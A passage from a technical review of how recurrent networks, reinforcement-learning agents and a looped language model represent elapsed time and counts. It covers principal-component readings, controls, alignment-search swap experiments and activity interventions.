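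The findings are more consistent about where time codes come from when a task doesn't require them. The ramps of Lin and colleagues appeared in the pathway that predicted reward, and the time code in Cueva and colleagues' vibration network appeared only when the network had to predict the next stimulus. In both cases the network had to anticipate something, even though its answer didn't depend on timing. Neither result applies to the brief relaxation of activity after a cue, which needs no training.

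### Choosing controls

No single control covers all the alternatives, so the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to rule out.

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The decoder has learned the paths of individual trials | Hold out whole trials |
| Guessing would do as well | Compare with shuffled labels and with a constant answer |
| Smooth noise produced the trend | Run the same analysis on surrogate data |
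| The state is only settling after a cue | Plot the error against elapsed time, add known noise, and vary the strength of the cue |
| Training made no difference | Use untrained networks whose memory lasts about as long |
| Any trained network would show it | Train on a task with no timing, no value estimate and no need to anticipate |
| The axis tracks the fraction of the interval completed | Test the decoder on other interval lengths |
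| The code applies to only one stimulus | Fit after one stimulus and test after another |
| The time code is a sequence, not a ramp | Measure cumulative dimensionality |
| The decoder is reading location, count or another variable | Vary that variable independently of time |
| Behaviour doesn't depend on the time code | Change the activity along the time axis while the network runs |

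## Deciding which variable an axis carries in two timing agents

Several variables could explain a component that rises and falls with the interval an agent is timing. Elapsed time, the time left until the response, the expected reward, the agent's gaze position and its preparation for the next action can all change on the same schedule. These explanations predict different activity on particular trials, so even a published plot can rule some of them out.

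### An agent that reproduces intervals

Deverett and colleagues, then at DeepMind, placed their agent in a simulated laboratory where it looked at a screen and could shift its gaze slightly at every frame. The agent first looked at a central cross, and a target appeared elsewhere on the screen. Ready and Set cues then flashed 10 to 100 frames apart, and the agent had to wait that long again after Set before looking at the target. It earned a reward if its wait was within 20 frames of the interval between the cues, or within 12 frames once it had earned two rewards at that interval.

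The agent's average wait was almost exactly right at all ten interval lengths. It also did well at lengths it had not been trained on, so it had learned a general rule rather than just a list of ten durations.

The first principal component of the agent's cell state rose from Ready to Set, then fell, returning to its starting value when the response was due. Deverett and colleagues don't report the component's share of the variance or plot a second component, so the ramp could be nearly all of the activity or less than half of it. Smooth noise is unlikely to explain the ramp, because the turns in a noise component depend on the length of the recording, while these curves turn at the Set cue, which came at ten different times.

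The table gives six candidate variables 20 frames after Set, on one trial with a 40-frame interval and another with an 80-frame interval. Value means the reward discounted by a factor of 0.99 per frame, as in the agent's training. The last row is calculated on the assumption that the gaze moves towards the target at a constant speed throughout the wait.

| Candidate | 40-frame trial | 80-frame trial | Fits the plot after Set? |
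|---|---|---|---|
| Time since Ready | 60 | 100 | No, it would keep rising |
| Time since Set | 20 | 20 | No, the curves would coincide |
| Time remaining | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| Fraction of the wait completed | 0.50 | 0.25 | No, the curves would start level |
| Value | 0.82 | 0.55 | Yes, with the sign reversed |
| Share of the distance to the target still to cover | 0.50 | 0.75 | No, the curves would start level |

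Only time remaining and value directly match curves that are highest at Set on the longest trials and then fall. Preparation for the gaze shift could also fit, because if it builds up at a constant rate to a fixed level at the response, its score is the time remaining with the sign reversed.

The part of the trial before Set helps separate time from value. The agent can't predict when Set will come, so its expected reward depends on which interval lengths are still possible. If the agent always earns the reward, the value just after Ready is the average of $0.99^{2s}$ over the ten lengths $s$, which is 0.39. If Set has not come by frame 50, the remaining lengths are 60 to 100 frames and the value is 0.34. The value stays between 0.33 and 0.43 throughout the wait for Set. Rewards from later trials would multiply these values by about the same factor. Value is therefore nearly flat while the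 score climbs, so it can't explain the first half of the plot.

After Set, value is much harder to exclude. With $r$ frames remaining, the value is $0.99^r$, so each value corresponds to exactly one remaining time, and testing more interval lengths would not separate value from remaining time. Value also rises almost linearly during a 100-frame wait, from 0.37 to 1, and its correlation with elapsed time is 0.992.

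The simplest description of the whole plot is a counter that goes up by one per frame until Set and down by one per frame afterwards. Deverett and colleagues also use the word "counter", which is more accurate than "elapsed time" because the latter fits only the first half. The second half could still reflect value or preparation for the response, since a component can carry different variables in different phases.

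The interpretation also depends on which LSTM state was recorded. The scores in the plot cover a range of about 100, but the entries of a hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so no two hidden states of 128 units can be more than 22.6 apart. The plot must therefore show the cell state. Even if the ramp were spread evenly over all the units, each entry of the cell state would have to change by about 9, far beyond the range where tanh responds. The layers that choose the action receive the hidden state, so they must get a heavily compressed version of the ramp, which may look more like units switching on and off at different times. Plotting the hidden state in the same way would settle this.

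### Trials that would separate time, value and action

The cheapest test needs no new trials. The agent computes its own value estimate at every frame, so an experimenter can record that output and check whether the component follows it or the time remaining wherever the two differ. They will differ very little if the estimate is accurate. Changing the task would separate them better:

| Change to the task | Time remaining | Value | Preparation for the response |
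|---|---|---|---|
| A cue at the start promises a larger reward | Same | Higher | Same |
| The reward comes 50 frames after the response | Same | 39% lower | Same |
| The target appears on the left or the right | Same | Same | Different direction |
| A probe at a random moment asks whether the interval has passed | Same | No longer tied to the interval | Absent until the probe |

The agent would have to meet all these trial types during training, because it wouldn't know what an unfamiliar cue meant. The probe trials are the most informative because the agent must keep track of the interval but can't plan a movement for a known moment. If the score still fell by the same amount per frame after Set, neither value nor preparation would be a good explanation. If the fall disappeared while the answers stayed accurate, some other part of the activity would have to encode time.

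### Random recurrent weights

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random starting weights. Only the vision layers before the LSTM and the output layers after it could learn, yet this agent did as well as the fully trained one. Learning the task therefore doesn't require training the recurrent weights, and the ramp may not come from such training. They don't show the frozen agent's first component, so we can't tell whether it has the same rise and fall without recurrent training, or whether the agent does the task without the ramp.

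It is not obvious how a random LSTM can bridge 100 frames, because with typical random weights less than a thousandth of the cell state is left after ten. The vision layers may have learned to send inputs that hold the forget gates open. The frozen agent may also have used its gaze to keep time.

Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, report that frozen LSTMs failed on another timing task, in which an agent in a simulated 3D maze had to turn left or right depending on the length of a delay. This is weak evidence against DeepMind's result, because trainable LSTMs also failed there.

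Kabir and colleagues also built a version of the interval-reproduction task without a screen. The input was a single number that pulsed at the start and end of the interval, and the agent had to act within 20% of the correct time. Their LSTM agents learned quickly at short intervals but not at long ones. This version is well suited to checking the ramp because gaze can't contribute to it.

### Gaze as an external clock

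Deverett and colleagues found that an agent could still learn the task with a feedforward network in place of the LSTM, even though a feedforward network has no memory of earlier frames. This agent learned more slowly than the LSTM agent and did worse on new interval lengths. Its waits also varied more and were biased towards the middle of the range.

The gaze recordings show that the network used its own movements to time the interval. After Ready, the gaze moved along much the same path on every trial, so its position on the screen indicated how long ago Ready had come. When Set flashed, the gaze left this path and took another to the target. The later it left the first path, the longer it took to reach the target. The network had no internal record of time, but each new image showed where its earlier movements had taken the gaze. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that learned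 to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements.

The first component of the feedforward agent's hidden units also separated the interval lengths, though less neatly than the LSTM's did. A component that varies with time is therefore not evidence of an internal clock if the agent can see the results of its own movements. In this agent, the component may just reflect where the agent is looking.

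This way of keeping time has a limit. Suppose a memoryless agent always takes its most likely action and nothing in its surroundings changes except its own position. Its next position then depends only on its present one. With $n$ possible positions, it must return to an earlier one within $n$ steps and then repeat the same loop, so it can distinguish at most $n$ moments. This limit would matter on a small grid but hardly matters on a screen, which has room for many gaze positions.

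The recurrent agent may also have used its gaze to keep time. It held its gaze near the cross until Set, so gaze can't explain how it measured the interval. After Set, it moved its gaze steadily towards the target and arrived on time. It could have chosen a speed at Set and then relied on the gaze's position for the rest of the wait. The score would then fall during the wait without controlling the timing. An experimenter could test this by moving the gaze back towards the cross halfway through the wait. The agent would speed up to arrive on time if it followed an internal countdown, but would arrive late if it relied on position.

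### An agent that responds every four steps

The second published reading concerns an agent whose actions can't serve as a clock. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent performing an interval timing task*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. At each step the agent chose "Go" or "Interval", and the video advanced one frame either way. The agent gained 1 point for each correct mark and lost 1 point for each wrong or missed one. An episode lasted 20 steps, so the best possible score was 5.

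The agent used separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value, each with its own LSTM. The analysis covered the 256 hidden-state units of the action network. The first component accounted for 56% of the variance and oscillated with a period of four steps. The second accounted for 28% and also oscillated. The text gives a combined share of 86%, but the separate shares add up to 84%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because shares that round to 56% and 28% add up to less than 85%. The mismatch is too small to affect the interpretation.

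The shares look impressive, but a repeating signal has few dimensions by necessity. If the activity repeats exactly every four steps, the network has only four distinct states, however many units it has. Subtracting the mean makes the four states add up to zero, so any one of them can be worked out from the other three. The centred activity then spans at most three dimensions:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \bar{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{a}\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right) + \mathbf{b}\sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right) + \mathbf{c}\,(-1)^t$$

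The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ carry the four-step oscillation, and $\mathbf{c}$ carries a part that alternates at every step. With only three components, the first must hold at least a third of the variance and the first two at least two thirds. The same argument gives limits for other periods:

| Period, in steps | Most dimensions possible | Least share, first component | Least share, first two |
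|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% | 50% |

The 84% is therefore best compared with 67%, rather than with the 0.8% that two of 256 directions would hold if the variance were spread evenly. Pednekar and colleagues also trained agents with targets of two, three and five steps, and the first component held more than 50% of the variance in each. For the two shorter targets, exact repetition alone guarantees at least 50%. The real activity won't repeat exactly, because the network starts each episode from a reset state and the video changes, but it must nearly repeat for the agent to succeed.

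The paper's frequency analysis adds less than it seems to. It shows that the units oscillate at 0.25 cycles per step, and that units with large weights for the "Interval" action oscillate most strongly and peak when the response is due. But the agent picks its action from a weighted sum of these units' activity. If it marks every fourth step correctly, that sum has to be higher on those steps, whatever mechanism keeps the time.

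### Rhythm, action and reward

On every successful run, the position within the four-step cycle, the choice of action and the reward all repeat with the same period, so a component with that period could carry any of them. The separate value network makes value a less likely source than it would be in an agent with one shared LSTM. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that ramps appeared in the value pathway and oscillations in the policy pathway. Having separate networks doesn't help distinguish a clock from preparation for the next response.

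Pednekar and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from changing the video. The trained agent averaged 5.00 points out of 5 when every frame was blank or identical, and 4.35 when the frames were random. A blank video gives the network the same input at every step, so a network without memory would produce the same action probabilities throughout. The agent's timing must therefore come from its hidden and cell states rather than from cues in the video. The test doesn't show that the first component in particular matters.

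It is less certain that the network would keep cycling indefinitely. An oscillation that shrinks by 5% at every step still has 36% of its original size after 20 steps, which may be enough for five correct responses. Running the agent on a blank video for several hundred steps would show whether the rhythm sustains itself.

In a second experiment, the agent had to start timing only after a red frame, which appeared at a random point in a 40-step episode. No action earned or lost points before the red frame. The activity oscillated weakly and at frequencies unrelated to the target until the red frame appeared, then strongly at about the target frequency. The first two components explained 37% and 24% of the variance. These shares are lower than in the first experiment, as expected when a recording mixes two kinds of activity. The three-dimension limit doesn't apply to this recording.

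This is good evidence that the rhythm is specific to the task and doesn't occur whenever the network processes video. But the red frame also marked when the agent had to start responding, so timing and preparation for action began together. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that the reward structure drives the change at the cue. Reward may well have shaped the change during training, but in the trained network the red frame more likely triggers it.

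An experimenter could separate the rhythm from the response by training the agent to skip two responses after a special frame and then resume on the beat. A clock with a four-step period would keep cycling through the 12 steps between responses, while preparation for the response would build up only once, near the end. The agent might instead learn to time a single 12-step interval, which would suggest that the original rhythm was part of producing frequent responses rather than a general timer.

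Agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random videos failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs coherent visual input to develop its timing, but not afterwards. This is plausible, but they describe only one agent for each kind of video, with the same amount of training as the original. Repeated runs with more training would show whether these agents can't learn or just learn slowly.

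Pednekar and colleagues also compare the agent to the striatal beat frequency model, in which brain cells measure an interval by detecting when many oscillating neurons peak together. The resemblance is loose because the agent's units take on the target frequency themselves, so the output layer does not need to detect when different rhythms coincide. They acknowledge this difference and call the comparison exploratory.

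### Timing inside a longer task

The leading components are harder to interpret when timing is only part of what the agent does. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025), each agent moved around a small grid, put an onion in an oven, waited for it to become soup, and delivered the soup to a counter. Cooking took 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps, depending on the agent, and nothing indicated when the soup was ready. Half the agents also had to compare numbers during the first four steps of cooking.

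To measure timing, Pednekar and colleagues recorded when the agent first tried to take the soup, counting an early attempt only if the agent kept trying until it succeeded. At all four cooking times, the agents with the number task made this first check significantly later. The researchers point out the similarity to people, who also tend to wait too long when they time an interval while doing something else. The later checks could come from interference between the two tasks, but they could also come from less complete learning. Both groups trained for 100,000 steps, but one had a harder task to learn. With a cooking time of 10 steps, the agent that compared numbers delivered only about 53% as many soups as the one that didn't.

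Pednekar and colleagues found no clear evidence of a timer in the components of the LSTM's hidden state, which oscillated with several peaks per cycle and reset after each delivery. Some agents without the number task showed oscillations at or above the frequency of the cooking time, but even a perfect match in frequency would be weak evidence of a timer. If an agent repeats the same 14 steps for every soup, its activity can contain the frequencies 1/14, 2/14, 3/14 and so on. Because 2/14 equals 1/7, the activity can match the frequency of a seven-step cooking time even if the network has no separate timer for cooking.

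An agent without an LSTM also learned to deliver soup. It put the onion in the oven and then tried to take the soup at every step until it succeeded. This works because early attempts carry no penalty, so good performance on the task doesn't show that an agent is keeping time.

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, turned the cooking game into a benchmark with a second measure, the number of different action sequences an agent uses while waiting. If an agent always repeats the same sequence, it may be using its movements as a clock, as DeepMind's feedforward agent did. Recurrent agents with 125 or 256 units usually waited before checking and used many different sequences, while memoryless agents started checking almost at once.

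However, the measure counts two sequences for an agent that moves up and down from one starting position and left and right from another, even though each could be a fixed routine that marks time. Moving the agent to another square while it waits would be a more direct test. If the agent uses its movements to keep time, this should change when it checks the oven.

Constant checking was useless in another of the benchmark's tasks. The oven signalled when the soup was ready, and the agent had to deliver it to one of two counters depending on whether it had cooked for a short or a long time. Among the runs that learned to deliver soup, 8.3% of the memoryless ones also learned to choose the right counter, compared with 75% to 100% of the recurrent ones, depending on the network. Pednekar and colleagues contrast this with the success of DeepMind's feedforward agent. They attribute that success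 to temporal-difference learning, which learns by comparing successive predictions of reward, and conclude that such learning isn't enough for this task.

The number of available positions may explain much of the difference. When the soup is ready, only a memoryless agent's own position can indicate how long cooking took. The grid has at most 15 squares, and counters occupy some of them, so the agent soon has to retrace its steps. DeepMind's agent had a whole screen to move its gaze across. Running the memoryless cooking agent on a much larger grid would test this explanation. If it is right, the success rate should rise with the same learning method.

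## Reading counts from hidden states

A counter has to change its state when an item arrives and only then, whereas a clock has to change its state at every step. If an item arrives at every step, the two behave identically, and plotting or decoding their states can't distinguish them.

### How recurrent networks count

An LSTM can count in a single entry of its cell state by holding the forget gate at 1. With the input gate also at 1, it adds a candidate of +1 to count up or −1 to count down. With the input gate at 0, it leaves the count unchanged. These values are the limits of the gate and candidate ranges, so a strong input of the right sign gets very close to them.

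*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compared ten-unit LSTMs and GRUs on two artificial languages. Strings in the first language consist of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, and checking them takes one counter. The second language adds $n$ c's to the end of each string, so checking takes two counters.

| | LSTM | GRU |
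|---|---|---|
| First language, trained up to n = 100 | Errors beyond n = 256 | Errors beyond n = 38 |
| Second language, trained up to n = 50 | Errors beyond n = 100 | Errors from n = 9 |
| Accuracy on random test strings | 100% and 98.6% | 87.0% and 86.9% |

In the LSTM trained on the second language, two entries of the cell state clearly rose and fell with the counts. The GRUs had no such clear counting units.

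Counting is harder for a GRU because it averages each old value with a candidate instead of adding to it. Suppose the candidate always has a weight of 5%, and is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The first a moves the unit by 0.05, but the twentieth moves it by only 0.019. After 20 a's the unit is at 0.64, and it takes only about 10 b's to bring it back to zero. To count correctly, the network would have to adjust its gates to the current count and hold them at exact intermediate values. Similarly, a simple recurrent network can count in small steps near the middle of the tanh curve, where it is almost straight, but larger counts push the network out of that region.

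These limits apply to unbounded counting. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proved that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can still count to 20 or track whether a count is odd or even. GRUs performed best overall in *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of languages that finite automata can recognise. In one test, networks had to accept strings with an even number of a's. The GRU was right 99.96% of the time, while the LSTM and the simple network performed at chance.

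Trained LSTMs don't count without limit either. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates never quite reach their extremes, so a network might count up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. The error after $n$ a's and $n$ b's is then $0.01n$, which reaches half a step at about $n = 49$. If an error of half a step is enough to cause a wrong answer, an LSTM that fails just beyond $n = 256$ has a mismatch of about 0.2%. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) notes that studies often don't explain why networks stop generalising at an arbitrary length, and a small mismatch is a likely reason. According to *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023), almost all trained LSTMs fail on sequences of 1,000 symbols.

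*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports steadier results over a shorter range. LSTMs trained on strings of 2 to 40 symbols kept their accuracy on strings of 41 to 500, even when training changed only the output classifier. So, as with DeepMind's frozen LSTM, success on the task doesn't show that training shaped the recurrent weights.

### Separating count from time

Adding blank steps at random seems an obvious way to separate count from time, but it works less well than one might expect. If each step contains an item with probability $p$, the correlation between the step number and the count so far is

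$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{(1-p)\,m}{p\,V}}}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the step numbers and $V$ is their variance. For steps 1 to 20, $m$ is 10.5 and $V$ is 33.25, so with $p = 0.5$ the correlation is still 0.87. For steps 1 to 100, it is 0.97. An axis that carries only time would therefore look like a good count axis in any analysis that pools all the steps.

The experimenter needs to compare different counts at the same step, and the same count at different steps:

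| Step | Items so far | Score on a pure count axis | Score on a pure time axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Even this can mislead if the network remembers only recent items. A unit that keeps 80% of its value at each step and adds 1 for each item soon forgets early items. Yet its value at step 20 has a correlation of 0.66 with the total count across trials, because trials with more items overall also tend to have more recent ones. Comparing trials with identical last ten steps but different numbers of items before them would remove most of this effect, and a true counter would still separate those trials.

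### Grant's number tasks

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to match a quantity. Each sequence starts with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens and an end token. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test generalisation.

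In the Multi-Object task, each demonstration token is one of three kinds, and the response token is a fourth. In the Same-Object task, the same token is used for demonstrations and responses. The current token then doesn't indicate whether to count up or down, so the network has to store whether the trigger has appeared.

Grant and colleagues trained five GRUs and five LSTMs on each task, mostly with 128 units, and analysed them once they were more than 99% accurate. They considered two programs that the networks might have learned:

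- The one-counter program adds 1 for each demonstration token and subtracts 1 for each response. It stops when the count returns to zero. A second variable, the phase, records whether the trigger has appeared.
- The two-counter program counts the demonstrations and the responses separately and stops when the totals match. It also keeps track of the phase.

The first two principal components of a Multi-Object GRU suggest the one-counter program. The state moves along a line during the demonstrations, jumps sideways at the trigger, and moves back along a parallel line during the responses. The first two components of a Same-Object GRU fit neither program. The state jumps back to the start of a parallel line and then moves in the same direction as before. Its speed and stopping point during the responses depend on the quantity.

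### Testing a program by swapping

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to compare the programs with the networks' behaviour. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier swapping methods assumed that each variable had its own group of units. They illustrated the problem with a two-unit network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit carries a mixture of them. Swapping one unit between runs can give the wrong answer, but undoing the rotation before the swap always gives the right one.

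One swap in the counting task works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source sequence and save its hidden state after three demonstration tokens. The count is 3.
2. Run it on a target sequence with one demonstration token, the trigger and one response. The count is 0, so the network would now produce the end token.
3. Rotate both hidden states with the same matrix $Q$, which describes them along new axes.
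4. Replace the target's values on the axes assigned to the count with the source's values, and leave the other axes alone.
5. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.

In one equation, this is

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\left((I-D)\,Q\mathbf{h}^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\mathbf{h}^{\text{source}}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each swapped axis and a 0 for every other axis.

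Suppose a network has two units and moves 0.1 along (0.8, 0.6) for each item and 0.5 along (−0.6, 0.8) at the trigger. The source state is (0.24, 0.18) and the target state is (−0.30, 0.40). Rotating them onto these two directions gives (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.5), where the first value encodes the count and the second the phase. Replacing the target's first value with the source's gives (0.3, 0.5), which rotates back to (−0.06, 0.58). The network then has a count of 3 but is still in the response phase. Replacing the target's unit 1 value without rotating would have given a count of 4.3 and about a third of the correct phase value.

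The two programs make different predictions for this swap:

| Swapped variable | Responses still to come |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Count, in the one-counter program | 3 |
| Demonstration count, in the two-counter program | 2 |
| Response count, in the two-counter program | 1 |

The matrix $Q$ isn't known in advance, so the experimenter trains it while the network's weights stay frozen. For each of 10,000 training swaps, the program supplies the tokens that should follow, and gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to make the network produce them. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of new swaps for which the network gets every remaining response token and the end token right.

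### What the swaps showed

Grant and colleagues also tried a more general linear alignment, which replaces the rotation with an invertible linear map and an offset, so the axes don't have to be at right angles. The table gives the accuracy for each variable as a percentage.

| Network and task | Alignment | Count | Phase | Demonstration count | Response count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | Orthogonal | 94.6 | 93.7 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
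| GRU, Multi-Object | Linear | 99.1 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| GRU, Same-Object | Orthogonal | 37.0 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| GRU, Same-Object | Linear | 99.1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | Orthogonal | 99.3 | 99.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | Linear | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | Orthogonal | 95.8 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | Linear | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

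With an orthogonal alignment, the one-counter program fits both kinds of Multi-Object network much better than the two-counter program. This is strong evidence that the networks' behaviour depends on a shared count, since a count taken from the demonstrations can control how many responses follow.

The Same-Object GRUs fit poorly. Even their 37% for phase is below the score of about 50% they would have gotten if the state had been left alone. Two randomly chosen positions are in the same phase about half the time, and a swap between them should then change nothing.

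An orthogonal alignment fails when the directions for two variables aren't at right angles. Suppose each item moves the state one unit along (1, 0), and the trigger moves it five units along (0.8, 0.6). The trigger then shifts the state four units along the count direction. If the source comes from before the trigger and the target from after it, swapping the values along (1, 0) removes this shift and makes the count four too low. A linear alignment can correct for the phase before swapping the count, which may be why it raises the accuracy to 99%.

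That doesn't mean the Same-Object GRUs run the one-counter program, because the linear alignment fits the two-counter program almost as well. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these networks have distinct count and phase variables. They suggest that both programs fit because the single count is the difference between the two totals. This explains only half of the result, since the difference doesn't determine the two totals. The high accuracies for the two-counter program suggest that the hidden states also carry a second number, such as the original quantity. The networks might not normally use this number, since subspace interventions carry a general risk that a swap can work by activating directions that are otherwise idle.

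Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to match the Same-Object plot. During the responses, it always covers the same distance, in steps whose size depends on the quantity. In a Same-Object GRU, the program reached 58.1% with an orthogonal alignment and 89.4% with a linear one. Under the linear alignment, it fits less well than the one-counter program, which the plot seemed to rule out.

The variables also occupied more than one dimension. The swaps in the table replaced 16 or 64 dimensions, whichever worked better. With a linear alignment and one dimension, swapping the count still worked 94.4% of the time in the Multi-Object GRUs, but 68% in the Same-Object ones. Swapping individual units worked much less often. In an LSTM with 20 units, two closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour 39.9% of the time.

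Even in the Multi-Object GRUs, the count wasn't a perfectly discrete variable. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Both the networks and the alignments were trained more on small counts, so the errors may partly reflect limited training on large ones.

### What the component plots left undecided

The Multi-Object plot happened to suggest the right program but could not establish it, because a network with two counters could produce much the same plot. In such a network, each demonstration might move the state one way along a line, and each response might move it back along that line and slightly in a new direction. The first component would then mostly show the difference between the two totals. A later component would hold the information needed to separate them, but its variance would be too small for it to appear in the plot. The plot also doesn't show whether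 the responses depend on either component.

The plots and swaps do not show whether these networks count tokens or time steps, because every step in the demonstration phase adds an item and every step in the response phase removes one. A clock that runs forwards until the trigger and backwards afterwards would pass all the tests above. The agent of Deverett and colleagues could likewise solve its task with such a clock.

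Grant and colleagues recognised this problem for transformers, which have access to each token's position. They trained some transformers with "void" tokens that didn't count towards the quantity and made up about 20% of the demonstration phase. Swaps based on each token's value, rather than its position, were 93.5% accurate in those transformers and 80.0% accurate in the ones trained without void tokens, which had apparently relied partly on position. They trained the recurrent networks only on sequences without void tokens. Training these networks with void tokens, and repeating the swaps between runs with different numbers of them, would show whether void tokens affect their counter.

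A count subspace found on one task may also not work on another. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the method to swaps between networks, with a separate rotation for each network. Besides the tasks above, he trained networks to respond with the remainder after dividing the quantity by four, or with the quantity rounded to the nearest multiple of three. The swaps showed that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

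### A possible iteration counter in a language model

There is much less direct evidence for a counter in Huginn, the language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn processes each token with two initial layers, repeats a block of four layers, and finishes with two more. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* explains that $r$ passes through the block make Huginn equivalent to a network of $4 + 4r$ layers. The block starts from a random state and receives the input again at every pass.

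*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* calls a state that keeps drifting in one direction a "slider". Its main example is the token "wrong" in a message about someone at school, plotted on components fitted to the trajectories of all tokens in the message. The paper says only that the model "could use" this drift "to implement a mechanism to count how many iterations have occurred". The same kinds of movement reappeared from different random starting states. A counter would need this property, since its value should depend on the number of passes rather than on where it started.

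But slow convergence could also produce drift. The same paper reports that the state settled especially slowly around the word "wrong". A state that settles this slowly can move along a straight line in gradually shrinking steps, like the imperfect integrator described earlier, and a decoder could recover the pass number from it.

Blayney and colleagues later measured how common sliders are. They ran Huginn for 128 passes on every problem in a school mathematics test set and compared each token's state after each pass with its final state. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), sliders made up about 0.01% of tokens. With the long prompt from the original orbit plots, orbits rose to 0.13% of tokens, but sliders rounded to 0.00%. An equally long prompt of padding tokens produced fewer orbits, so length alone didn't explain the effect.

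Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye. They classified a token as having reached a fixed point if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. A state can therefore be up to 18 degrees from its final direction, so a small, steady drift would not register as a slider. They also tested mathematics questions rather than the kind of message in which the original slider appeared. Their results make a large drift unlikely as a general mechanism for counting passes, but the test could have missed a weaker signal.

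*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that Huginn's repeated block acts as a contraction, which means that each pass brings different states closer together. The measured ratio was 0.892. If differences shrank by that factor at every pass, only 2.6% would remain after 32 passes. Repeating a contraction on the same input leads to a single fixed point, where the state no longer indicates how many passes have taken place. Halving the number of passes also raised Huginn's prediction error by only 0.0018 nats (the unit of the usual training loss), so on average its predictions hardly depend on completing a particular number of passes, though a few tokens could be exceptions.

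Smaller looped models can repeat a computation without an external pass number. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied a transformer that was trained to follow chains of links and normally received an extra input identifying the current pass. Retraining it without that input still produced a working model for three of four random seeds, compared with five of five with the input. The models that worked without it may have developed their own counter, or may not have needed one.

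*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) connects a pattern on the components more closely to a computation. In a model trained to report whether a count was odd or even, the state cycled through four positions as the passes continued. To test this connection, the researchers replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned an answer to each position. Because the cycle repeats, the position gives the pass number only modulo four. The table doesn't change the state during the computation, so it tests only whether the answer can be read from the state.

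A first check for Huginn would be to fit a decoder for the pass number on some tokens and test it on others. A general counter should use the same direction for every token, whereas ordinary convergence would probably take each token along a different path. A second check would be to start the model from a state saved at pass 20 and see whether the score continues from there or starts over. None of the Huginn studies described here reports moving the state along a slider to see whether the prediction changes, so the suggestion that the model uses the slider to count remains untested.

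## Testing an axis by changing the activity along it

To find out whether a network uses an axis, an experimenter has to change the activity along it while the network runs and measure the effect on its behaviour. The crudest changes show only that the network depends on the activity, but more controlled ones can show which variable the activity represents and how much it changes the response.

### Four ways to change a score

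Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a component of length 1 and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ the average state, so that the score is $z = \mathbf{a}^\top(\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$. To replace the score with a chosen value $z^*$ and leave the rest of the state alone, the experimenter computes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (z^* - z)\,\mathbf{a}$$

after an update, and passes $\mathbf{h}'$ to both the output and the next update. The other scores stay the same because the other components are at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$.

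In the two-unit network worked out by hand earlier, the first component was (0.8, 0.6) and its score rose by 0.2 per step. At step 2 of trial A, the state was (−0.44, 0.42). Adding 0.2 to the score moves the state to (−0.28, 0.54), which is the state at step 3. The network would then be one step ahead, but its state would still encode which stimulus it had received.

Removing a component means setting $z^* = 0$ at every step, which holds the score at its average. If performance drops, it depended on the variation along that component, but the drop doesn't show what the variation was for. This removes only one direction, whereas the lesions of Lin and colleagues removed everything the chosen units carried.

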